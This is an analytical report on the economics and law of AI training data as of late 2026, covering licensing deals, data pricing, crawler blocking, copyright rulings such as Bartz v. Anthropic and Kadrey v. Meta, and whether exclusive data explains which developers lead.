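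*Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) explains that Yahoo pays one fee for access to all the members' content, and that the fee rises with the revenue of the business using it. The collective then divides the money among members according to how their content is used. Deck (2026), in Nieman Lab, quotes an example in which a publisher earns less if an AI product only checks a fact against its article than if the product displays detailed results and credits the source. This is a sensible way to pay for answers, but it would be hard to apply to training, because nobody can cheaply trace an answer back to particular documents. Yahoo also publishes news itself and was among the first supporters of RSL, so the fact that it joined is weak evidence that frontier developers will do the same.

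The BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Financial Times* and two other British news organisations founded the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) in February 2026 to agree on common standards for AI licences. SPUR does not sell licences for training or for displaying content. More than 40 members joined in October, including the *New York Times* (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). The *Times* has a licence with Amazon, announced in May 2025, that covers both training and the display of summaries and short excerpts.

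Rob Kelly, who once ran a magazine company's licensing business, has compiled a list of 99 AI licensing deals. The Media Copilot reports that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, but that Kelly now considers training the emphasis in only 40% to 50% of deals. The real decline may be smaller, because a licence can include training without emphasising it. The list also counts deals rather than their dollar value. Still, the decline is consistent with removal experiments, in which old news articles added little to a model that had the rest of the web, and with the fact that archives cannot supply current news.

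Kelly does not think AI companies have finished buying training data, since people record more of the world every year.

### Why data is hard to price

A buyer can't judge text without seeing it, but a buyer who has seen it can copy it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas compare this to the market for used cars, where sellers know more than buyers. Suppose half of all private archives are worth $10 million to a developer and half are worth nothing, and the developer can't tell which is which. It will offer no more than the average, $5 million. An owner who knows an archive is good and wants $6 million for it will refuse. That leaves mostly worthless archives for sale, so the developer will lower its offer.

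A developer can test a sample of an archive by training a small model on it before paying for the rest. But a small trial may not predict what the archive would add to a frontier model, and a sample doesn't show whether the seller owns the rights. Ownership can remain unclear even after careful investigation, because a platform may have collected text from thousands of people under several versions of its terms.

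A contract can require a developer to delete the text it bought, but deletion doesn't undo the training of models that have already used it. The owner of an old archive therefore has only one good chance to charge each developer for it, while a news agency can sell new material every day. This gives publishers another reason to prefer retrieval licences.

The money also doesn't reach most of the people who could write more, because a platform or publisher usually keeps it. A higher price therefore does less to increase supply than it would in an ordinary market. If Google pays more for Reddit posts, Reddit earns more, but a programmer who might answer a difficult question there has no more reason to do so than before.

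Some payments may also include money to avoid or end a lawsuit. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper *Folha* settled its case against OpenAI with a commercial deal in 2026. The size of such a deal doesn't show how much of the money was for the text.

### What ten trillion tokens would cost

Book prices show how far these payments are from a general price for training text. Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 for each work in a 2025 legal settlement. For a book of 130,000 tokens, this gives

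$3,000 / 130,000 ≈ 2.3 cents per token

At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would cost about $230 billion. HarperCollins' $5,000 a title comes to 3.8 cents per token, or about $385 billion for 10 trillion tokens. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even the lower cost would equal more than three years of revenue at that quarter's level.

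Nobody pays this, partly because developers can download so much text for free from sources such as Common Crawl instead of buying an archive. They can also repeat or rephrase text they already have and pay only for the compute.

By the Chinchilla formula, doubling the training data from 10 trillion to 20 trillion tokens would lower the loss by only about 0.017 if model size stays the same. At a flat price per token, the extra tokens would cost another $230 billion. So the most a developer would sensibly pay per token falls as it buys more, unless the new text covers something its corpus lacks.

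Sellers can accept far less than 2.3 cents per token because the text already exists and another copy costs almost nothing. They gain from almost any fee, provided the deal does not reduce their other sales. Kelly calls licensing income "gravy" and suggests that News Corp's roughly $50 million a year from OpenAI may exceed the profit of most of its publications.

The settlement price covers copying that had already happened, and the HarperCollins price covers a selection of books that one buyer wanted. Neither is a price for text in bulk. At HarperCollins' price, the $100 million that Meta once considered spending on book licences would have covered 20,000 titles. Those titles would have supplied 2.6 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text.

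### Data spending against compute spending

AI companies don't publish a separate total for data spending. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* divides costs into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, with no category for data purchases. The available figures vary widely in quality.

| Spending | Amount a year | How firm the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute | Close to $40 billion | Fairly firm for one quarter, then multiplied by four |
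| OpenAI's compute | About $50 billion | A commitment for 2026, not a record of spending |
| All data vendors | About $7 billion | One person's estimate, with no stated source or method |
| Anthropic's learning environments | Over $1 billion | A plan that the press reported in September 2025 |
| Five text licences | About $200 million | Reported prices, some of them upper or lower limits |

The first figure comes from *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, which Epoch AI published in November 2026. It puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. As a rough check, Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue and a net loss of $23.3 billion that quarter, so its total costs were about $40 billion, easily enough to include $10 billion of compute. However, Rubio-Licht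 attributes the loss largely to computing costs, and a compute bill smaller than revenue can't explain that. The two writers may be counting different things.

DePue's July 2026 estimate of $7 billion for data vendors, which excludes work inside the AI companies, is at least plausible. DePue also repeats a rumour that Mercor has revenue of $2 billion, which would be more than a quarter of the total. It isn't clear whether the $7 billion includes licences, but those with known prices are too small to change it much. Reddit's licence with Google, News Corp's with OpenAI and Meta, the *New York Times*'s with Amazon and Dotdash Meredith's with OpenAI come to about $200 million a year, assuming all five are still running. Many other licences have undisclosed prices, and some of the licence money pays for retrieval.

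Taken at face value, DePue's estimate of $7 billion equals about 8% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute spending. This understates data's share of the spending on building models, because much of the compute serves customers. Barber and Denain cite a projection of $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2026. If Anthropic uses a similar share of its compute for research, the two companies spend about $34 billion a year on research compute, and $7 billion is about a fifth of that. The true share for outside data is lower, because the vendors also have other customers, but including in-house data work would raise the share.

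Publishers hope for much more. Mather Economics, a firm that analyses publishing, estimated in November 2026 that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue, as Guaglione reports. At its current revenue, Anthropic alone would pay $10 billion to $24 billion a year, at least 50 times the five known licences combined. The estimate comes from an economic model that uses scaling laws for training data, and no frontier developer has agreed to pay anything close to it.

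AI developers pay far more for new work by experts than for existing articles and posts. This supports DePue's case for commissioned data, but not the idea that AI companies must buy ordinary web text from its owners. Low spending on web text doesn't show that it matters little to a model, because developers got most of the web for free.

DePue predicts that data spending will exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. Spending would have to nearly double every year to get there from $7 billion. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so unless that growth slows sharply, data will take a smaller share of their budgets even if DePue is right.

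## Who can withhold web data

Developers pay little for ordinary web text partly because its owners can't easily keep them out. Economists call a good excludable if its owner can withhold it from people who don't pay or have no permission. A private archive is excludable until its owner shares it. A public web page mostly isn't, because the server sends the whole page to every reader's browser, and a crawler that requests the same address usually gets the same text.

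An owner also can't recall copies that other people have already made. Suppose ten people hold copies of a text, and each has an 80% chance of deleting theirs when the owner asks. The chance that at least one copy survives is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

and anyone can make more copies from that one.

### Text and chips as points of control

Chips are much easier to withhold than web data. They are physical objects, and nobody else can use a chip while one developer's training run occupies it. A training run of GPT-6 Astra's estimated size would occupy about 270,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days, assuming each runs at 40% of its top speed. By contrast, FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens take up roughly 60 terabytes at about four bytes a token, which fits on three large hard drives.

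Sastry, Heim and colleagues give four reasons why governments can regulate AI through chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Large clusters are detectable, owners can exclude others from using them, regulators can count them, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Public web text has hardly any of these properties. Outsiders can't tell whether a laboratory has downloaded Common Crawl, and millions of people write the pages it contains.

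A government that wants to slow AI development, or influence who does it, has much more to gain from controlling chips than from controlling web text. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Developers can get around these controls by smuggling chips or renting them in other countries, but the controls can still raise a rival's costs. No American agency can take English web pages away from a Chinese laboratory that already has them. Rules about training data mainly bind developers within a government's own reach, so they are better suited to steering those developers than to slowing foreign ones.

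Governments have more control over unpublished text. They can keep sensitive laboratory results or public records out of open archives, for example, but they have to decide before the first release.

### robots.txt, logins and Cloudflare

The oldest tool for restricting crawlers is robots.txt, a short text file that site owners have used since 1994 to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. An owner who doesn't want OpenAI to train on a site can use the file to disallow every page for OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot. But the server still delivers the pages to a crawler that ignores the file or uses a different name. The file also affects only future visits, so a site that blocked GPTBot in 2024 remains in archives that copied it earlier.

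A robots.txt file has little legal force by itself in the United States. In the publisher Ziff Davis's suit against OpenAI, a federal judge ruled in 2025 that robots.txt doesn't control access to a site under the law against bypassing digital locks, because it is only a request.

A login is an effective barrier because the server sends pages only to people with an account. It can also strengthen a legal claim, because users accept terms when they sign up. But the site loses casual readers, and search engines may stop showing its pages, which is especially harmful if the site depends on advertising. A determined developer can also still open accounts or find the text elsewhere.

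Cloudflare's servers relay traffic between about a fifth of all websites and their visitors, so the company can block a crawler before its request reaches the site. It recognises crawlers by their declared names, network addresses and behaviour. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers on new customers' sites unless the customer chose to allow them.

At the same time, Cloudflare introduced pay-per-crawl. When a crawler requests a page, the server replies with the code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. If the crawler's operator has agreed to pay that much, the crawler repeats the request with confirmation attached and receives the page. Cloudflare then collects the money and passes it to the site. At a tenth of a cent per page, crawling 2.7 billion pages, as Common Crawl did in April 2024, would cost $2.7 million. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but most university groups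 couldn't.

Barriers of this kind work only if the server can distinguish crawlers from human readers. In September 2026, about 300 publishers asked the US Congress to ban AI bots that hide what they are (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). Reddit has sued the AI search company Perplexity over a similar problem. A judge found it plausible that Perplexity conspired to get around access controls by obtaining Reddit's posts through outside data scrapers (Tobitt, 2026, *News generative AI deals revealed*). The ruling only lets the case continue, but it suggests that evading a working barrier carries more legal risk than ignoring robots.txt.

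### How much of the web is closed

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), the best-known measurement, examined the robots.txt files and terms of service of about 14,000 websites used in open corpora. In one year, from 2023 to 2024, site owners used robots.txt to fully block AI crawlers from about 5% of the tokens in Google's C4 corpus, and from about 28% of those in its largest and most actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the corpus.

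These three figures measure different things. The 45% covers legal terms that crawlers can't easily read and that many developers probably ignore. The 28% is higher than the 5% because large, professionally run sites, which are also the most likely to publish valuable new text, block crawlers far more often than small ones. Fan and colleagues' later figure of 8% for FineWeb-Edu, as of January 2025, suggests that the share across a whole corpus was still only moderate.

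By blocking crawlers, sites have so far withheld much more of the web's new text than of its old text. By the estimates above, people add perhaps 3 trillion good tokens to the web each year. If sites blocked 28% of that, a developer who respected the blocks would lose about 0.8 trillion tokens a year. About 31 trillion tokens in DCLM's archived pool pass RefinedWeb's rules, and anyone can still download them, but they don't cover this year's news or new software faults.

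### Bartz v. Anthropic

If a technical barrier fails, an owner can sue. In the United States, AI developers usually claim fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. They tend to favour transformative uses, which serve a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

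*Order on Fair Use* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California's ruling on the main questions in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, gives the most detailed account of how a frontier developer acquired books. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022. It came to believe that books were the most cost-effective way to build a world-class model, but it grew worried about the legal risk of training on pirated copies.

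In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey wrote to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. Anthropic instead bought millions of printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

The company called this Project Panama and wanted to keep it secret, according to an internal document quoted in *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026). Price puts the cost at tens of millions of dollars. Literary Hub quotes a proposal to scanning companies for scanning between 500,000 and two million books in six months.

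Judge William Alsup reached a separate conclusion about each thing Anthropic had done:

- Training on the books was fair use, because it was "exceedingly transformative".
- Scanning a purchased book was also fair use, because the digital copy merely replaced the paper one.
- Keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use, even if Anthropic later trained on some of them.

The three authors who sued did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books, so the ruling doesn't settle what happens when a model repeats copyrighted text.

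Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated books. A second judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, and Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books covered. The judge rejected some class members' argument that the amount was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). The payment of about $3,000 a book is four times the usual legal minimum of $750 per infringed work, but far below the maximum of $150,000 for deliberate infringement.

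On Alsup's reasoning, an author has little power to withhold a published book from a developer willing to buy one copy. If Anthropic spent $50 million on two million books, each cost $25, less than a hundredth of the per-book settlement price and an even smaller fraction of what HarperCollins charges for a licence. The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review the ruling, so other judges can still disagree.

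### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also ruled for the developer in 13 authors' case against Meta, but for much narrower reasons. He was most concerned about market dilution, in which a model can help people produce so many competing books that human authors sell fewer, even if none of the new books copies an old one. He considered this harm highly relevant, but ruled for Meta because the authors had not presented the evidence to prove it.

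Meta won on fair use, so the Authors Guild overstates the decision in reading it as holding, in essence, that unlicensed training is not fair use. But later plaintiffs can learn from the reasoning what evidence to bring, which makes the decision much less useful to other developers than Alsup's.

Parts of the dispute continue. Meta downloaded the books through BitTorrent, whose users usually upload parts of a file to others while downloading it. The authors say that Meta therefore distributed pirated books. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can’t Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta’s Seeding Defense* that Meta calls the uploading an unavoidable part of a fair use, although a Meta engineer had written a script to limit it. In September 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Meta to hand over the command records of every server it had used for these downloads.

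The authors have also asked for permission to appeal the ruling on training, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. On 28 October 2026 Chhabria took over three more suits by authors against Meta, as noted in PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026).

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The owner won the third case, this time in an appeals court. Ross Intelligence built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. To train it, contractors wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages labelled from great to irrelevant. They based thousands of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors at Thomson Reuters write for its Westlaw service.

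On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) that copyright protects Westlaw's headnotes and that Ross's use of them was not fair. Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's. The ruling upheld a lower court's finding that Ross infringed 2,243 headnotes.

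The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, sums up its view in the title of an article by Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. But the facts are a poor match for a chatbot, since Ross's product returned existing passages and wrote nothing new, and the judges stressed that theirs was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The ruling binds lower federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in New York or California, where the largest AI cases are. It would probably most help a specialist publisher whose material a developer used to build a competing product. The owner of a legal or medical database might benefit, but the owner of a cooking blog in a corpus of trillions of tokens probably wouldn't.

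### The New York Times case

The largest of these disputes has no ruling on fair use yet. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers have joined the consolidated proceedings. On 4 September 2026, both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein in New York to decide central questions without a trial. Rijo (2026) reported on 2 November that he had not yet ruled, in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

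The publishers say the companies took 10.8 million articles, while OpenAI found only 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chat logs, as PPC Land reports. That is about one per 830,000 logs. OpenAI's figure is evidence that ChatGPT rarely recites articles, but it doesn't measure the harm that most concerned Chhabria, because a chatbot can replace a newspaper without quoting it. On this point the publishers can cite the head of ChatGPT, who wrote that AI products were "largely substitutive" and posed an "existential threat" to publishers, as quoted in Abu-Fadel (2026), *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*.

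The publishers want damages for each article. At the legal minimum of $750 each, 10.8 million awards would total $8.1 billion. The total could be far lower, because the law counts a collection, such as a whole newspaper issue, as one work when calculating damages.

Stein could also rule separately on training and retrieval. Rijo describes a brief from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side. The foundation argues that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. A ruling along these lines would give publishers power over today's news but very little over training. Recent licences have been moving in the same direction.

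### The rules in Europe, Japan and Britain

Other legal systems rely less on case-by-case judgments. Their rules for commercial training differ mainly in whether an owner can refuse.

| Place | Commercial training on public text | The owner's power to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Depends on fair use | Through access barriers or a successful lawsuit |
| European Union | Allowed if the developer has lawful access | Yes, by a notice that software can read |
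| Japan | Generally allowed | Only if the use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests |
| United Kingdom | No general exception | Yes, for training that takes place in Britain |

A 2019 EU directive lets anyone who can lawfully read a text copy it for computer analysis, unless the owner has reserved that right. Owners can't opt out of a separate exception for research organisations. Since August 2025 the AI Act has also required developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. According to the Act's introduction, this should apply wherever the training takes place. Many leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have signed a code of practice in which they promise to follow robots.txt and not to bypass paywalls. Following robots.txt used to be voluntary, but the file now has something close to legal force in Europe,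 at least for future crawls.

The exception may not cover everything a model retains. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them.

Japan amended its copyright law in 2018 to allow copying for analysis, provided that the purpose isn't to enjoy the ideas or feelings the work expresses. A developer may therefore train on a novel, but may not rely on this exception to copy it for readers. Under official guidance, the exception doesn't cover free copying of a database sold for computer analysis, for example, because that would destroy the database's market.

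### The race argument in copyright policy

In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers could use data freely and American ones lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". The US Department of Justice made a milder version of this argument in the New York Times case. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September, argues that training on copyrighted text is fair use and that ruling otherwise would threaten national security. It says licence fees would put American companies at a disadvantage against rivals in countries that don't consistently respect American intellectual property. But it takes no position on whether having to pay would threaten the industry's existence.

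Rights holders think this argument is really a commercial one. Digital Content Next, a trade body for online publishers, calls it lobbying "masquerading as national security policy". In a passage quoted by Publishers Weekly, Chhabria called the idea that adverse rulings would stop AI "ridiculous". Chhabria reasoned that AI products should earn billions or even trillions of dollars, so companies will find a way to pay for the works if they really need them.

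OpenAI is right that a rule in one country binds only some competitors. A Chinese laboratory can train on archived English pages regardless of what an American judge decides. Requiring permission for training would also probably cause a much greater loss than the opt-out experiments suggest, because copyright protects nearly every web page as soon as it is written, whether or not the site blocks crawlers. Developers would need millions of licences, often from owners they couldn't identify, or would have to train on a far smaller corpus.

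How much this would help China depends on the remedy. A requirement to pay into a common fund would raise costs without removing any text. An order to delete models or stop using most of the web could do serious damage, but a court would be reluctant to go that far when it could award money instead. OpenAI's claim that the race would be over seems much too strong for any outcome short of a broad ban.

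The US administration's policy framework of March 2026 states that training on copyrighted material doesn't break the law, and encourages Congress to consider a collective licensing system without requiring anyone to buy a licence. Neither the framework nor the Justice Department's filing binds a judge, so the courts still have to decide. The EU kept its opt-out and made developers responsible for respecting it. The British government proposed a similar opt-out as its preferred option in December 2024, but writers and musicians objected strongly, and in March 2026 it said it no longer had a preferred option.

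### Who loses when the web closes

Companies that copied the web years ago lose the least when websites withhold their data. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have their old crawls, and under American law a new robots.txt file doesn't require them to delete anything. Their models trained on that text can also rephrase it or help filter new pages. Withholding data also protects these companies to some extent, because later rivals can't make the same copies.

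Companies with enough money can buy much of the data they lack. Anthropic's settlement was the largest known in a US copyright case, but it equals about eight days of the company's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Known text licences cost far less per year than the settlement. Wealthy companies can also afford to scan books, pay per crawl and defend themselves in court for years.

A newcomer with neither old crawls nor much money is in a harder position. The Justice Department warns that if training required licences, only the largest technology companies might be able to pay, leaving them with an oligopoly. This is a stronger argument than the one about China, since a fixed fee or a lawsuit costs a small company a much larger share of its budget. A licence that charged a percentage of revenue would largely avoid the problem, as a company with no revenue would pay nothing. Even if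 courts ruled that training was fair use, newcomers would not be equal, because websites could still require logins and block crawlers.

Public archives make withheld data less of a problem for newcomers. They can start from FineWeb or DCLM's corpus, as many already do, though they mostly have to do without recent pages from large sites. A reasonably large project can also respect site owners' wishes. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich trained Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters released in 2025, on 15 trillion tokens. They removed data from sites that blocked AI crawlers, including pages crawled before the block.

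*Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* notes that developers often cite the threat of lawsuits as a reason for revealing less about their training data. Outside researchers then can't check what a model learned from or study how its data affects it. The obvious alternative is text that is out of copyright or openly licensed, but the paper lists practical obstacles, including unreliable ownership records and the cost of digitising printed text.

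A group led by EleutherAI, a nonprofit research laboratory, has since overcome some of these obstacles. In 2025 it released Comma, a pair of 7-billion-parameter models trained on one and two trillion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. They performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were at least two years old by then. Researchers can therefore do useful work without anyone's permission, but they have far less text than the companies whose models they want to understand.

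## Whether better data decides who leads

Exclusive data has not decided who builds the best models. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI lead, although they started without any service that had collected people's posts for years. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, all own such services, with large private collections of writing, pictures or video.

### What each developer holds

Google has the most. People upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, according to an estimate quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Salience of Data*, an investment newsletter. If somebody talked through all of it at 150 words a minute (9,000 words an hour), a year of uploads would contain

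500 × 525,600 × 9,000 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 3.2 trillion tokens

of speech. That is about as much as the good text the whole web gains in a year, though music, silence and repetition would reduce it a great deal. The pictures also show how objects and people move, which text describes poorly.

Google has also scanned more than 40 million books for its book search. At 130,000 tokens each, they hold about 5 trillion tokens, roughly 20 times what two million scanned books would give Anthropic. Google doesn't disclose how much of this material it uses to train Gemini. Google's search engine also gives it an index of the web and records of which results people click. Meta has the public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and SpaceXAI has those on X.

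Some of these holdings are less exclusive than they look. In 2024 the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos, or about 12 billion tokens assuming the same talking speed. Anyone with enough money can buy and scan books. Willison (2026) describes how reporters hid a tracking device in an order of about 1,000 books and followed it to an Amazon building in Las Vegas, where workers scan large numbers of books, destroying them as they do so.

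Rich companies can also crawl the web themselves. Microsoft's technical report for MAI-Thinking-1, as quoted by Willison, describes a private crawl of 1.2 trillion pages, several times Epoch AI's estimate of Google's index. Microsoft removed adult sites, piracy and pages excluded by its own policies, which left 794 billion pages. It then removed sites with a lot of AI-written text. Yet Microsoft's main claim for the model was that people preferred it to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's best model at the time.

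### The rankings of late 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, introduced a new version of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. The index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The table shows the best score the company published for each developer over the following three weeks.

| Developer | Main exclusive data | Score |
|---|---|---|
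| Anthropic | Scanned books, records of coding work | First, with Claude Fable 5.2 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT conversations | About 62 |
| Google | YouTube, scanned books, search records | 61 |
| Moonshot | Nothing comparable known | 46 |
| Meta | Facebook and Instagram posts | 44 |
| SpaceXAI | Posts on X, records from the coding tool Cursor | No higher than 50 in October |

Two other rankings also put OpenAI or Anthropic first. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks.

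Google's position changed much faster than its data holdings. It had gone more than seven months without a large new model when it introduced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September. Argon scored 23 points more than its predecessor on the old version of the index (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Four weeks later Google ranked first (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 18 November it was third, about a point behind OpenAI (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Google had YouTube and its search index throughout, so they can't explain these changes, although it may have commissioned new training tasks in the meantime.

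A large collection of books and web pages should help most with factual knowledge, and some evidence supports this. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reports that Google's small Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 50.5% of questions correctly on a test of facts, compared with 21.1% for Meta's small Muse Ember. However, Ember declined to answer 64% of the questions, and the two models may differ greatly in size. Among the largest models, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest accuracy on this test by mid-November. If Google's archives give it an advantage in knowledge, Anthropic and OpenAI have made up for it.

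### Google's crawler and its regulators

Google's crawler may be harder for rivals to match than Google's archives. Publishers lose little by blocking OpenAI's crawler, but blocking Google's removes their pages from Google Search. Cloudflare's chief executive said in late 2025 that Google's crawler accessed about three times as many web pages as OpenAI's.

Publishers can use robots.txt to opt out of Gemini training while staying in search results, but this doesn't keep their pages out of the AI summaries Google displays above those results. A Google DeepMind executive testified in 2025 that Google's search division could also train its own AI on pages whose owners had opted out. According to an internal document shown in court, honoring the opt-outs had removed 80 billion of the 160 billion tokens in one collection.

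Regulators have approached this in different ways:

- **United States.** A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he ordered it to share parts of its index and some records of users' behaviour with qualified competitors. He rejected the government's request that publishers be allowed to refuse AI uses. The shared index data mostly identify pages, so a rival still has to crawl them.
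- **United Kingdom.** The Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, which allows it to set special rules for the company. In January 2026 it proposed letting publishers keep their pages out of Google's AI summaries.
- **European Union.** In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Google had used publishers' pages and YouTube videos for AI on unfair terms. In January 2026 it opened separate proceedings on how Google must share search data with rivals, including whether AI chatbots should qualify.

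The British proposal would weaken Google's hold over publishers, while the American order helps competitors catch up. Neither takes away data Google has already collected. They probably matter more for products that answer questions with current web pages than for training, since older pages are available from other sources.

### Developers who use only permitted text

Some developers instead exclude most or part of the web from their training data. Common Pile is an 8-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, government documents and computer code. EleutherAI's group used it to train the two Comma models. The table compares them with Meta's Llama models of the same size, using the group's own test results.

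| Model | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU (%) | HellaSwag (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10²² | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| Comma 1T | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10²² | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| Comma 2T | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 |

Each pair used about the same compute, so most of the difference should come from the text. The models trained on openly licensed text did better on exam questions and on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but much worse on everyday common sense. The group saw a similar pattern when it trained small models on equal amounts of text from different corpora. Models trained on Common Pile beat those trained on FineWeb on tests of academic knowledge but did worse on most others, probably because Common Pile has few personal blogs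 or pages about hobbies and sport.

Better-selected web text gives even better results. DCLM's 7-billion-parameter model beat Comma 2T by about 14 points on MMLU with 1.3 times as much compute. Llama 3 8B did only slightly better than DCLM's model, but used almost nine times as much compute as Comma 2T. The scoring methods may differ slightly, but at this size the choice of text seems to account for most of the gap in scores between Comma 2T and Llama 3 8B.

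The limited amount of permitted text would be a much bigger problem at the frontier. At four bytes a token, 8 terabytes is about 2 trillion tokens before filtering, and Comma 2T already repeated some sources up to 16 times. A model trained with GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute at Chinchilla's ratio would have to go through the whole collection about 28 times.

Apertus, the Swiss model trained without sites that block AI crawlers, loses much less performance. It is the same size as Llama 3.1 70B and was trained on about as much text, so training each model took roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On six tests of language and common sense, Apertus averaged 67.5% and Llama 67.3%. Apertus did worse on knowledge tests such as MMLU. The missing sites are only one possible cause, because its developers also devoted a large share of its training to languages other than English.

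Apertus came out in September 2025, more than a year after Llama 3.1. By the public estimate, GPT-6 Astra took about 150 times as much compute to train as Apertus. That difference is so large that nobody can tell from the two models' scores how much Apertus loses by respecting site owners' wishes.

### How far open-weight models trail

Developers of open-weight models provide a better test, because some of them use far more compute than Apertus but still have few exclusive data sources. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

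These lags have no clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. The method dates a closed model's score from the model's public release, so the true lag is longer if the developer had the model earlier.

The measured lag depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, but a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. When Artificial Analysis based most of its index on private questions or answers, Kimi's gap with the leader grew from 3 points to 12.

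Developers can raise their scores on public tests by training on similar tasks, so the private test results are probably more accurate. Even so, a lag of eight to ten months is short for companies with so little exclusive data.

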